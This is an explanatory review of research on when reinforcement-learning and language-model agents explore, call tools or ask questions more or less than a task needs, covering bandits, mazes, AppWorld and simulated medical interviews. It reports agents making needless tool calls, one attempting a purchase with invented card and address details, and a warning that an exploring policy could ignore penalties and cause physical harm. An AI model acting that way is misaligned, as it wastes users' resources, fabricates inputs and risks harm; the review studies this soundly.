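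The inference has limits. Extra probes earn no reward in free episodes, so an agent with time left over might stand still or wander. If the free period is barely long enough to explore the task, the agent will learn to explore efficiently but not what to do with spare time. Counting reward from every episode also does not fully separate the effect of knowing the task from the effect of elapsed time. In the RL² mazes, the agent found the target in the first episode 99% of the time, so knowing the target's location almost always coincided with being in the second episode.

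### Settling down on familiar tasks

Bandits are a simpler setting in which to watch an agent stop exploring. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machine arms, each with its own unknown payout rate. The agent has a limited number of pulls and must find a good arm while earning as much as it can. It can learn about an arm only by pulling it, and each pull of an inferior arm loses reward on average. Needless exploration therefore lowers the agent's reward throughout training, unlike in an episode where exploring carries no penalty.

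Mikulik and colleagues compared recurrent networks with Bayes-optimal agents on four kinds of two-armed bandit, with 20 pulls per episode. Across ten training runs, the networks earned virtually the same reward as the optimal agents and moved towards the better arm in the same way. An agent that settled on an arm after a fixed number of pulls, whatever the results, would have earned less, so on these tasks the decision to stop exploring must depend on the evidence.

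Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of the two agents. To play optimally in a bandit that pays either 1 or 0, an agent needs to remember only the number of successes and failures for each arm. They could translate the trained network's internal states into these counts and recover nearly the same choices. Translating the counts into network states worked less well. The researchers suspect that the networks also store irrelevant details, such as the order of the results, because training doesn't push them to discard these.

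The match is strong evidence for a narrow claim. The similarity measure for bandits captures only differences in reward, so it would not detect a wasted action that didn't reduce reward. Mikulik and colleagues also say the match requires that the network can represent the best strategy and that training reaches it. They warn that harder tasks may violate either condition, and they leave open what suboptimal strategies would result.

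In the RL² experiments, Duan and colleagues' agent earned 439 on average with 50 arms and 500 pulls, while the Gittins index, a mathematical rule for choosing arms, earned 464. When they trained the same kind of network to imitate the index's choices, it did as well as the index. The network could therefore represent a better balance between exploring and earning than reinforcement learning had found.

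Duan and colleagues also tested RL² in randomly generated worlds with 10 states and 5 actions, each of which would take 140 numbers to describe fully. RL² earned more than the best hand-written method over 10 episodes (156 to 150), but less over 100 episodes (1,914 to 1,974). Ten episodes are too few to learn such a world properly, and Duan and colleagues think RL² did well over 10 episodes because it stopped exploring sooner than the other methods.

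Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, looked for the conditions under which agents explore without a bonus for it. They retrained Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, to estimate the value of each action from a record of past actions and rewards. One test was a three-armed bandit whose arms kept the same payoffs for blocks averaging 30 episodes. The other was Frozen Lake, a small gridworld (a world made of squares) where the agent must reach a goal without falling into holes, and earns more the sooner it arrives.

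| Average length of a block | Bandit score | Gridworld score |
|---|---|---|
| 30 episodes | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 10 episodes | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| 3 episodes | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 1 episode | 0.04 | −0.05 |

The agent also needed memory. When Rentschler and Roberts shortened the record it could read from 1,024 tokens to 32, its bandit score fell from 0.70 to about zero. A score of 0 equals random play, and 1 matches an agent that knows the best choices from the start. In the gridworld, where episodes are longer, shortening the record only to 256 tokens lowered the score from 0.67 to 0.12.

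The scores in the bottom row can't establish what Rentschler and Roberts conclude from them, which is that exploration vanishes when nothing learned in one episode applies to the next. If the arms change after every episode, exploring cannot help, so an agent that explores and one that doesn't both score about zero. Two hand-written strategies that explore by design also scored about zero in the bandit. The conclusion would be direct evidence that agents don't explore needlessly, but testing it would require counting the agent's choices.

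Rentschler and Roberts did study the choices in another bandit experiment. The agent's choices varied from trial to trial at first and became steadier with experience. It had trained only on the reward from the current episode, so training had not rewarded it for gathering information that would help later. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that it approximates Thompson sampling, a strategy that draws a plausible payoff for each arm from its current beliefs and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Choices under this strategy naturally vary less as the beliefs become more certain. They acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of this mechanism.

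If the explanation is right, the agent's early choices aren't strictly probes, because it doesn't make them in order to learn. Its choices vary when it has little evidence and become consistent when it has more. Part of the early variation may also come from the test, which began each trial with a different random history. This mechanism worked less well in the gridworld, where the agent scored 0.41 when it trained on the current episode alone and 0.67 when its training also gave weight to later episodes.

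Rentschler and Roberts also mapped where the agent spent its time in one gridworld over ten trials. In the first three episodes, the agent spent 85% of its steps on the starting square and one neighbour, which doesn't quite fit their description of wide exploration giving way to efficient paths. The clearest change was in the share of steps spent in holes, which fell from 9% early on to 0.2% from the eighth episode. In some trials the agent found the goal early by chance and stopped exploring, and in others it never found the goal and kept walking into walls.

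### Learning not to explore

The opposite failure appears when exploring means giving up short-term reward. Norman and Clune demonstrate this in *First-Explore, then Exploit* (2023) with a ten-armed bandit and 100 pulls. The first arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The average rewards of the other nine vary around 0 from one bandit to the next, but the best of the nine typically gives about 1.5. A good player tries the unknown arms, accepts some poor results, and then stays with the best one.

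RL² usually failed to learn this. An untrained agent has not yet learned to return to a good arm after finding one, so it earns about 0 per pull from unknown arms, compared with 0.5 from the first arm. Training therefore makes it pull the unknown arms less often, which gives it fewer chances to learn to return to a good one. Four of the five training runs ended with an agent that pulled the first arm 100 times and collected exactly 50.

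| Strategy | Total when the first arm pays 0.5 | Total when the first arm pays 0 |
|---|---|---|
| RL² | 56.1 | 117.9 |
| UCB, a standard bandit rule | 116.8 | 116.1 |
| Thompson sampling | 123.3 | 122.7 |
| First-Explore | 127.7 | 128.4 |

RL² got less than half as much reward when the first arm was better. The network could clearly learn the task, since it did well when the first arm gave no reward. The safe option prevented it from learning to explore.

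Norman and Clune found the same in a gridworld they call Dark Treasure Rooms. The agent moves around a 9 × 9 grid for ten episodes of nine steps and sees only its own coordinates. Eight squares hold treasures or traps, with values between −4 and 2. A newly discovered object is worth −1 on average. One in three is a treasure, with an average value of 1, so each later episode in which the agent could return to it adds a third of a point to the expected score. Trying a new object therefore raises the expected total score only if the agent could return to it in more than three later episodes.

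In the version with traps, RL² and VariBAD (Zintgraf and colleagues' method) both settled almost immediately on staying nearly still and earned 0.2 in total. HyperX, which adds a temporary bonus for visiting new places, ended slightly below zero. More training didn't help. When Norman and Clune removed the traps, the three methods earned between 7 and 10.

First-Explore avoids the problem by training two policies. The exploiting policy is trained to earn as much reward as possible in a single episode, using what earlier exploration revealed. The exploring policy learns from episodes after which the exploiting policy beat its previous best, regardless of the reward the exploring policy itself earned. After training, Norman and Clune run the agent on new environments, where it explores for k episodes and exploits for the rest, and they keep the value of k that earns the most reward. In the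 treasure rooms, the agent explored for two episodes and earned a total reward of 2.0.

This agent is designed to switch from its exploring policy after k episodes, whatever it has found, so it would run that policy for the first two episodes even with a map of the treasure room. Another of Norman and Clune's tests shows how such a schedule can lose reward. In a 3D maze with four episodes, each of three locations has a 30% chance of giving a reward of 1 and otherwise gives −1, and the agent can collect from only one location per episode. The best plan is to try one location, return to it if the reward was positive, and try another only if it wasn't. With perfect navigation, this plan earns 0.64 on average.

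A schedule of exactly one exploratory episode earns at most 0.5, because the agent cannot try again after a bad result. A schedule of two that always tries two locations earns only 0.22, because the agent keeps searching after finding a good one. First-Explore earned 0.47, far more than the older methods but less than an agent could earn if its results determined when it stopped exploring. Norman and Clune propose replacing the fixed switch with a learned classifier that determines when the agent has enough information.

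They also warn that the exploring policy could be dangerous outside a simulation. Its own reward does not count, so penalties hardly influence it. A robot chef trying out a recipe, for example, might damage the kitchen or hurt someone. A method that corrects too little exploration can therefore produce an agent that largely ignores penalties, at least until it switches from exploring to exploiting. They suggest adding a separate safety penalty for exploration.

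It is unclear how far the failure extends to larger agents. The Adaptive Agent (AdA) is a DeepMind system from 2023 that learns new tasks in a large simulated world within a few attempts. According to Norman and Clune, its developers observed that it always maximized the reward of the current episode instead of the total over all episodes. Norman and Clune take this as a hint that AdA would also struggle to sacrifice early reward, but they didn't test this. If the observation is right, AdA experiments when it can do so while still earning high reward in the current episode, which would make needless probing that reduces reward less likely.

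These results are evidence against the idea that meta-training generally produces agents that explore too much. When exploring reduced immediate reward from the start of training, agents usually explored too little. The results do not rule out excessive exploration in an agent that explored throughout training with no loss of reward and faced such a loss only afterwards.

### Paying only for information the task needs

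*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) presents DREAM, a method that also trains exploring and acting separately but is more selective about what counts as useful exploration. Each task begins with a free exploration episode. Liu and colleagues identify the same vicious circle as Norman and Clune. For example, a robot chef has no reason to look for ingredients until it can cook with them, and it can't learn to cook until it finds them.

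DREAM avoids this circular dependence by giving each training task an identification number. A small network, the encoder, turns the number into a short code z. The acting policy learns to do the task from z, so it can practise cooking in kitchen 17 without first searching the kitchen. Training also penalizes the encoder for every bit of information in z. This penalty, called an information bottleneck, trains the encoder to leave out anything the acting policy doesn't need. The code for a kitchen should end up including where the ingredients are but not the colour of the walls.

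The exploring policy then learns to recover z by looking around. Another network, the decoder, guesses z from what the explorer has seen so far. Writing h for the explorer's history before a step, h′ for its history afterwards, q for the probability that the decoder gives to the correct code, and c for a small fixed penalty, the explorer's reward for the step is

log q(z | h′) − log q(z | h) − c

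In the two-door game, z would encode which door is correct. The decoder gives the correct door a probability of 0.5 before the first probe and 1 afterwards, so the probe's reward is log 2 − c, or about 0.69 − c. A second probe adds no information, so its reward is −c. An explorer in DREAM that already has the answer therefore loses reward by continuing, if it can end the episode instead.

Liu and colleagues tested the bottleneck in a gridworld with buses. Four coloured buses lead to places near four possible goals, and their destinations change from one task to the next. The destinations of the grey buses also change, but they never help the agent reach a goal. DREAM learned to ride the coloured buses and ignore the grey ones during its exploration episode. Without the bottleneck, the agent wasted its exploration on the grey buses and did badly afterwards.

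This is a clear case of needless probing by an agent trained with reinforcement learning, caused by a flawed reward. Without the bottleneck, z also contained the destinations of the grey buses, so the explorer earned reward for finding them out. In other tests, which contained no such irrelevant information, DREAM did about equally well with and without the bottleneck.

The methods that trained exploring and acting together mostly explored too little. In one 3D test, a sign behind a barrier showed the colour of the object the agent should collect, and collecting the wrong object carried a penalty of 1. DREAM walked round the barrier and read the sign. The agents trained on task reward alone never learned to read it and avoided all the objects.

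DREAM defines relevance across a whole family of tasks, which may be too broad for a particular job. In its cooking test, the recipe could change after the exploration episode, so the explorer was right to check every fridge. If a user then wanted only one dish, with one ingredient still to find, the same policy might keep opening fridges after finding it, because the explorer has had no practice in limiting its search to what a known request requires.

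### Changing the conditions after training

An agent that behaves well on familiar tasks may not do so when conditions change, and two studies tested this by running agents for longer than they had been trained to run. Mikulik and colleagues trained their agents on 20 steps and also ran them for 30, and the agents still behaved much like the optimal one. Duan and colleagues trained their maze agent on two episodes per maze and ran it for five. It kept reaching the target in more than 99% of the small mazes, but its average path grew from 39 steps in the second episode to 44 in the fifth. This increase reversed about a third of the 13-step improvement it had made between the first and second episodes.

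In larger mazes, which the agent had never trained on, it lost more of its early improvement. Its average path fell from 180 steps to 152 in the second episode but was back at 169 by the fifth. The agent still used some of what it had found, rather than exploring as if each maze were new, but it used less than before. Either fading memory or renewed searching could explain the increase. A shorter trial would be a more relevant test of needless probing, but neither study reports one.

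Norman and Clune varied the penalty for exploring, but they trained new agents for each level. With milder traps, where visiting a new object broke even after only one return visit, First-Explore earned 4.4 and the older methods still earned less than 1. This shows how the penalty affects what an agent learns, but not whether an agent trained with a small penalty would explore less if the penalty grew.

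Among these studies, a comparison by Liu and colleagues comes closest to revealing the task in advance. One rival method, IMPORT, receives the task's identification number during part of its training. In the cooking test, it solved the task when it had the number and failed when it had to explore. So an agent can learn to act directly on the number when given it. But IMPORT had trained with these numbers, and the test did not include an agent that had always had to identify the task by exploring.

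None of these studies measures how much an agent that learned to explore still explores when it is given the answer at the start. Nor does any of them make exploring lose more reward after training has ended. Both tests would take little compute with agents this small. To find out whether an RL² agent stops exploring because it has the answer or because the first episode has ended, one could give it the record of a successful search without the flag that marks the end of that episode. The agent would go to the target if it relied on the record, and would keep searching if it relied on the flag.

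## Tool calls that language-model agents do not need

In a tool call, a language-model agent sends a request to another program, such as a calculator, a search engine or a shopping app, and reads the reply. Unlike the small agents in bandits and mazes, a language model has often learned the answer from its training text before it makes any call. Researchers can check this by asking the question again without the tools.

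### Easy tasks with a tool available

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built a benchmark called When2Tool around this check. It measures what existing models do and doesn't train the behaviour in. Its 18 environments cover three reasons for needing a tool:

- The calculation may be too large. An easy task is 20 + 20, and a hard one multiplies numbers in the billions.
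- The model may not know the fact. An easy task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one asks for the year of a treaty that the researchers invented.
- The model may lose track of a procedure it understands. An easy task asks for the output of one line of code, and a hard one involves 20 rounds of a loop.

Sun and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. All are small or old compared with the leading systems of 2026. Given a neutral prompt, each model made about 2,100 to 4,400 tool calls on 2,250 test tasks. On the 750 easy tasks, the smallest Qwen model made 864 calls and the larger Llama model made 1,482.

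Some of these calls were needed. The smallest Qwen model solved only 37% of easy tasks without tools, so it needed tools for most of them. The larger Llama model solved about 75%, which makes its 1,482 calls harder to justify. Even if it had needed a tool for every easy task, 800 successful calls would have been enough, because only one of the 15 environments in this count requires two calls per task.

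The neutral prompt also gives no reason to limit calls, and a model that isn't certain of a sum has good reason to check it on a calculator. The prompts that discourage calls are therefore more informative. Telling the models to use tools only if necessary changed very little. Telling them that tools were expensive and to use them sparingly reduced calls by an average of 0.55 per easy task and 0.35 per hard task. But accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points on the easy tasks and 11.1 points on the hard ones, so the models had also dropped calls they needed.

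One would expect this if the instruction makes a model less inclined to call tools in general, without improving its judgment about any particular task. The larger Llama model was an exception. It made about 950 fewer calls when told they were expensive, and its accuracy rose by about a point.

Sun and colleagues also asked the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This removed some needless calls by the Qwen models but again reduced accuracy on hard tasks. The Llama models wrote that they would call a tool but never produced a valid call, and the smaller Llama model's accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2%.

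### Does the model register that it needs nothing?

To test whether the models had the relevant information internally, Sun and colleagues trained a hidden-state classifier for each one. They had the model answer 900 training tasks without tools and labelled each task by whether the model succeeded. They then fitted a linear formula to predict the label from the network's activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

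Given one new task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. When Sun and colleagues used the classifier to decide when one Qwen model should call a tool, the model got 90.4% of tasks right with about 0.76 calls per task. When they instead asked the model directly whether it could manage without a tool and followed its answer, it got 87.1% right with the same number of calls.

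The title's claim that agents "already know" goes further than this evidence. Large numbers and invented names are visible in the prompt, so the classifier may partly be detecting tasks that look hard. Sun and colleagues trained a second classifier only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. In the closest comparison, it led to 82.2% accuracy, against 84.8% for the original classifier, with nearly the same number of tool calls. They acknowledge that their results don't rule out surface cues. The original classifier also ranked tasks well within the easy group, but that group includes capital cities and cryptographic hashes, which are easy to tell apart by topic.

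A classifier can also find information that the network never uses. Sun and colleagues' intervention is more informative here because it changes what the model does. When the classifier predicts that no tool is needed, their program starts the model's reply with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, it starts the reply with a sentence saying that a tool is needed. The model then continues the reply, and may still do the opposite of what that sentence says.

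Averaged over the six models, the classifier cut calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. It removed more calls on easy tasks (0.66 per task) than on hard ones (0.24), a selectivity the prompts lacked. The effect on accuracy varied widely between models. The smaller Llama model lost 9.8 points, while the larger one gained 5.2. The larger model made nearly the same number of calls however readily the classifier recommended a direct answer, so the classifier probably contributed little to its improvement. The Qwen results are clearer. The 4-billion-parameter model went from 0.94 calls per task to 0.58, and its accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.5%.

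These results weaken the explanation that the models call tools because they cannot tell that they already have what they need. Adding one sentence was often enough to get a correct direct answer, and Shah and colleagues would count success after such a small adjustment as a sign of capability. But when Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter model on its own successful direct answers and on examples of tool use for tasks it couldn't do alone, its calls rose slightly, to 0.95 per task. With a larger set of 6,000 examples, they rose to 1.00. Sun and colleagues note that a stronger training method might still work.

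Even if a model registers that it needs nothing, calling a tool anyway doesn't show that it has a goal of gathering information. It may have learned to use a tool whenever one is available. That habit would produce the same calls, and the benchmark can't distinguish it from a goal. As with Gopher, one could test for a goal by removing the usual route, here the tool, and seeing whether the model finds another way to look up the answer.

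*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, that models misjudge which problems they can solve without tools. The researchers had models answer each maths problem 1,024 times without tools, then counted the calls they made when tools were available. Qwen3-8B still made 2.2 calls per problem on those it got right more than 90% of the time without tools, and it often made none on problems it almost never got right.

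This pattern fits misjudgment, but it would look the same if the model registered what it knew and failed to act on it. Zeng and colleagues infer misjudgment from the calls, whereas Sun and colleagues examined activations. The activation evidence bears more directly on the disagreement, despite the problem of surface cues.

### Equal credit for every step

Training is a plausible source of the habit. Many tool-using agents learn by group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which the model makes several attempts at the same task and a program scores each attempt by its final result. Attempt i, with reward r_i, then receives an advantage:

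A_i = (r_i − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If the advantage is positive, training makes everything the model wrote in that attempt more likely, and if it is negative, less likely. *PBSD* (2026) writes out the update for an agent that acts over many turns. Leaving aside a safeguard that limits large changes, the update is the average over the group of

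A_i × Σ_t Σ_k ∇ log π(token k of turn t)

where π is the probability the model gives to a token, and ∇ is the direction in which to change its weights to raise that probability. A_i depends only on the attempt, so every turn in the attempt gets the same credit. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey, describes this arrangement as simple and robust, but slow to pass credit back to important early steps.

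Suppose an agent makes four attempts at a task that requires reading one file, and two of them succeed. Success earns 1 and failure earns 0, so the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5.

| Attempt | Calls | Reward | Advantage of every call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the right file | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | Reads the right file, then makes three needless calls | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | Makes no calls and guesses wrongly | 0 | no calls to credit |
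| 4 | Reads the wrong file | 0 | −1 |

Training reinforces five calls here, and three of them are needless. Each needless call gets exactly as much credit as reading the right file.

The example shows how needless calls can gain credit, but not that they must become more common over time. If attempt 4 had also included three needless calls, they would have received −1 each, cancelling out the credit given to the others. Calls that don't affect success should be about equally common in successful and failed attempts, so their credit should average roughly zero over many groups. Equal credit therefore makes the training signal noisy, but another factor is needed to make needless calls steadily more common.

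Harder tasks could provide that help. If attempts that use tools succeed more often on those tasks, training strengthens tool use, and the network may carry the habit over to tasks where it doesn't need tools. Easy tasks would do little to correct the habit. When all four attempts succeed, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so training doesn't discourage the attempt with needless calls. This is the same tie as between the two door policies, except that here the agent does meet tasks it already knows. A limit on the number of turns can break the tie, but only when needless calls use up the turns and cause a failure.

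When Zeng and colleagues rewarded only correct final answers, tool use rose by 65% during training. When they changed the reward to balance correctness against efficiency, tool calls fell by 66.7% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 60.7% in a 32-billion-parameter one, with no loss of accuracy. This is stronger evidence than any count of calls by finished models, because changing the reward changed how often the models called tools.

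They also compared finished models on school maths problems that each model usually solved without tools. Models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools averaged 1.42 calls per problem, while general open models averaged 0.86. One of the trained models, ReTool-32B, averaged 3.09 calls on these simple problems and 2.90 on the ones it usually got wrong. These comparisons involve different underlying models, so training may not explain the whole gap. The leading commercial models ranged from 0.10 calls per simple problem for GPT-5.2 to 0.86 for Gemini 3.

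Most of these models also scored lower on the simple problems when they had access to tools. Zeng and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra material that calls add to the model's input. But some of it may be a statistical artefact, because they selected the simple problems using the same no-tool scores that served as the baseline. A problem that a model solved by luck would count as simple, and the model would tend to score lower on it in a second test, with or without tools.

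### Crediting calls one at a time

One remedy is to score each call by what it contributed. *TRACE* (2026) trains search agents this way, using a fixed copy of the model to estimate how likely the correct answer is before and after each call. The difference is the call's credit, so a search that adds nothing gets roughly zero. The paper also shows how a needless call can do harm. In five failed attempts, the agent had already gathered enough to make the correct answer likely, but after one more call it no longer was. These cases were selected to illustrate the method, so they don't show how common the problem is.

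Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, train agents that write code to crop or enlarge an image before answering a question about it. Their program makes the agent answer once before the code runs and again afterwards. It scores each answer +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, and subtracts the first score from the second. A difference of zero can mean two things, and the method treats them differently:

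- If both answers were correct, the call was redundant. The credit for the final answer goes only to the reasoning that came before the call.
- If both were wrong, the call failed to solve a problem that the agent couldn't solve alone. The method withholds the blame, so that the agent keeps trying tools on hard questions.

The 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 68.1% over twelve benchmarks, compared with 63.7% for the best similar agent. A method that punished every unhelpful call would have discouraged the agent from trying tools even when it needed them. But both methods score a call by its effect on the current answer. A failed call can also show the agent how an unfamiliar tool works, which may help only later.

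### Unfamiliar tools

In *ToolCompass*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how discouraging trial calls during training affects this kind of learning. They trained agents in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps for tasks such as ordering a product or editing a playlist. None of the training tasks required the simulated Amazon or Gmail. The test included 168 tasks that needed only familiar apps and 417 that needed at least one of those two. The agents could read descriptions of the new apps' functions but had never practised with them.

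A pilot study compared GRPO with MatchTIR, a method that also rewards an agent for making the same calls as a reference solution. On tasks with unseen apps, the MatchTIR agent made fewer calls and rarely ran out of turns, but completed fewer tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks that agents built on two sizes of Qwen3.5 completed in the full comparison.

| Training method | Familiar apps, 4B | Unseen apps, 4B | Familiar apps, 9B | Unseen apps, 9B |
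|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 58.3 | 56.8 | 70.8 | 61.2 |
| MatchTIR | 69.1 | 54.0 | 75.6 | 58.3 |
| *TRACE* | 69.1 | 55.2 | 74.4 | 57.8 |
| ToolCompass | 70.6 | 64.8 | 78.2 | 70.0 |

Fang and colleagues tested five methods that give feedback on individual turns. With the smaller model, all five beat GRPO on familiar apps but did worse on unseen ones. With the larger model, three of the five showed this pattern.

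Another language model then sorted the agents' calls on unseen apps into calls that directly advanced the task, trials that revealed something useful, and unproductive trials. Human reviewers agreed with its labels on 86% of a sample. The GRPO agent averaged 31.6 calls per task, including 10.5 useful trials and 12.8 unproductive ones. The MatchTIR agent averaged 20.9 calls but only 4.2 useful trials, so its training had removed more than half of the useful trials.

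One example shows both useful and unnecessary trials. The GRPO agent had to buy a pair of earphones on Amazon with the cheaper of two gift-wrapping options. It worked out which was cheaper and tried to place the order with made-up numbers for the card and address. The app rejected them, and the agent learned from this trial that it needed the numbers stored in the account. It looked those up and then had everything it needed to order, but it made ten more calls, checking the browsing history, wish list, reviews and several other pages, and ran out of turns without buying anything.

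The MatchTIR agent also identified the cheaper wrapping but stopped after 15 calls without trying to check out. The ToolCompass agent placed the same failed order as the GRPO agent and looked up the same two numbers. It then made two needless calls before completing the purchase.

The ten calls after the address lookup were clearly needless probing by an agent trained with equal credit, and they caused the task to fail. The calls alone don't show why the agent kept looking. It may have lost track of what it had already found, which would be a capability failure. Fang and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their argument, so it may not be typical, although the average of 12.8 unproductive trials suggests that it wasn't unusual.

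The value of a trial call depends on what the agent already knows about the tool. An agent that has placed a hundred orders in an app learns nothing from placing another with made-up numbers. In a new app, the same call may be the quickest way to find out what the app requires. Training that discourages the call in familiar apps can leave the agent stuck in a new one, unless the agent also learns to recognize unfamiliar tools.

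Fewer trials may not have caused MatchTIR's lower success. MatchTIR also trains the agent to follow particular solutions, which may have made it worse at new apps. A cleaner test would train otherwise identical agents with different penalties for each call. ToolCompass shows that an agent can make fewer calls and still do better in unseen apps. Its agent averaged 26.5 calls there, with 12.6 useful trials and only 4.1 unproductive ones.

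ToolCompass adds a second objective to GRPO, based on what each function does, instead of penalizing tool calls. Fang and colleagues sorted AppWorld's functions into 14 classes, such as searching, creating and deleting. Training then makes the network's internal representations of calls in the same class more alike, and those of calls in different classes less alike. The representation of a song search on Spotify ends up close to that of a product search on Amazon, so an agent that has practised with one has a better idea of where to start with the other. This affects which tools the agent tries, but doesn't directly teach it to stop once it has what it needs.

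Penalizing calls addresses stopping more directly, but the evidence for it is narrower. Zeng and colleagues reported their large reductions in calls on maths problems, where an agent has little to discover about its tools. It is unknown whether an agent trained with their balanced reward would still make useful trial calls in an unfamiliar app.

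## Teaching question-asking agents when they know enough

A penalty on every call makes an agent probe less, but it doesn't help the agent recognize when it has enough information. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) train a language model directly on that decision, using pairs of nearly identical conversations, one in which it should stop asking questions and one in which it should continue. To build the pairs, they have to measure how likely the agent is to succeed after each question, which is easy in a simulation but much harder elsewhere.

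### When another question is worth the delay

At each step, the model either continues its inquiry or ends it. If the inquiry ends after step t with answer y_t, the reward is

γ^t × r(x, y_t)

where x is the problem, r is the score for the answer, and γ is a number no greater than 1 that shrinks the reward with every step. Suppose γ is 0.95 and an answer now would be right 30% of the time. If one more question would raise that to 80%, asking it is worth 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, so the model should ask. If the next question would then raise 80% only to 82%, asking it is worth 0.78, and the model should stop.

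The first test bed is a simulated medical interview. One language model plays a doctor who asks questions, and another plays a patient who answers from a written case. After each answer, a third model reads the conversation so far and attempts a diagnosis 50 times. The share it gets right is the success rate at that point. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-3B, reads the conversation and decides only whether the interview should end.

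The second test bed is mathematical reasoning, where the model thinks instead of asking questions. The stopping model reads each segment of reasoning and either lets it continue or forces an answer. This isn't strictly probing, because no new information arrives from outside, but the decision is still whether to continue or stop. Han, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, found that reasoning models have enough information early in their reasoning. When Han and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to stop sooner, its output on Olympiad problems shrank by 46.3% and its accuracy improved by 4.6%.

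Stopping late can also make the answer worse. The project page for *CaRT* gives the invented example of a patient with chest pain and trouble breathing. A doctor who asks nothing more wrongly diagnoses a heart attack. Asking about stress reveals signs of a panic attack, the correct diagnosis. But if the doctor then asks about family history and learns that the patient's father had a heart attack, the doctor returns to the wrong diagnosis. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports a similar pattern in airline and retail tasks. Allowing a moderate number of clarifying questions raised success from about 15% to over 21%, but allowing more brought no further gain or lowered success.

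Without training, Qwen2.5-3B was bad at deciding when to stop asking questions. In three example interviews, it rarely chose to stop, however much the doctor had learned. Across the main test set, letting it decide when to stop led to about the same diagnostic success as ending every interview after a fixed number of questions. Liu, Qu and colleagues also gave it 102 conversations, half with enough information and half without. It decided correctly on 56.7% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

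### Why successful transcripts teach the wrong lesson

Training a model to imitate interviews that ended well may not teach it to stop when it knows enough, because other things change along with the doctor's knowledge. By the time the doctor knows enough, the conversation is usually long, and the last answer may sound confident. A model that stops whenever the conversation is long fits many of these transcripts as well as one that stops when it has enough information. The two door policies tied in training for the same reason.

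Liu, Qu and colleagues trained one model this way for comparison. In the three example interviews, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, apparently regardless of what the patient had said. Such a model might stop too soon in a hard case and ask needless questions in an easy one. If a patient described everything relevant in the first message, the model would still lean toward continuing because the conversation was short.

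Their remedy for the medical interviews has four steps:

1. They search the training interviews for a single exchange that raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. The conversation up to and including that exchange becomes the "stop" example.
2. They delete the exchange and have GPT-4o write a different final question. If the success rate after the patient's answer is still 30% or higher, they try another question until it falls below 30%. This version becomes the "continue" example.
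3. They give GPT-4o each conversation with its correct decision and have it write a reason for the decision.
4. They train the model to produce the reason and then the decision.

In the panic-attack case, the "continue" version replaces the question about stress with one about family history of respiratory disease, and the patient reports none. Both conversations contain the same number of exchanges, so the model can't use length to decide whether to continue and has to use what the patient said. The "continue" label is also justified, because at least one helpful question, the one about stress, hasn't been asked.

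The "stop" label is less reliable because the procedure doesn't check whether the model would do better by asking another question. A jump in success from 10% to 60% meets the requirement, but another question might raise success to 90%. With γ at 0.95, asking it would be worth 0.86, compared with 0.60 for stopping, so the model should continue. The procedure doesn't use γ to choose the labels. It teaches the model to recognize a large gain in information, which often coincides with the best time to stop, but not always.

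The full training set also brings back some of the shortcut of judging by length. The pairs supplied about 1,950 conversations, half labelled "stop" and half "continue". Liu, Qu and colleagues then added earlier portions of interviews, all labelled "continue", until the set had about 4,780 examples and only a fifth were labelled "stop". The pairs discourage the model from relying on length alone, but length remains a clue because short conversations still tended to be labelled "continue".

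For mathematics, changing one reasoning step often affected the answer too little, so the researchers removed a longer run of steps, until answering from the remaining steps was reliably less successful.

### What the pairs changed

The model trained on pairs reached a higher diagnostic success rate than a fixed number of questions would have given, and it stopped at the large jump in success more often than the other models. Liu, Qu and colleagues plot these comparisons but don't state the success rates in the text. Only 51 of the 261 main test conversations had a jump large enough to count towards the stopping measure.

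The researchers also tested the method with parts removed and found that the pairs made the largest difference. A model trained on pairs without written reasons became much more likely to stop at the exact exchanges where diagnostic success rose sharply. Adding reasons improved the results further and made the model's decisions less abrupt.

However, the evidence for the written reasons is mixed. The table shows two further tests on the same 102 conversations. In the first, the model decided whether to stop. In the second, the researchers trained a classifier on the model's hidden states from most of the conversations and tested it on the rest.

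| Model | Correct decisions | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 56.7% | 58.1% |
| Trained on pairs | 84.9% | 64.5% |
| Trained on pairs with reasons | 66.3% | 77.4% |

Adding reasons made the model's own decisions considerably worse on this test. Liu, Qu and colleagues suggest that the final layer of the model without reasons was fitted too closely to this kind of example, and that the classifier results show the model with reasons has better internal representations. But they tested the classifier on only about 30 conversations, and the margins of error overlap widely, so the drop in correct decisions is the more reliable result.

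Asking the model to state its confidence in a diagnosis helped slightly when the model had trained on ordinary transcripts, but did not significantly improve the full method. Further training by reinforcement learning, which rewarded stopping once success reached 50%, gave strong results in the medical interviews but made them longer. In mathematics, it made the reasoning slightly longer without improving performance.

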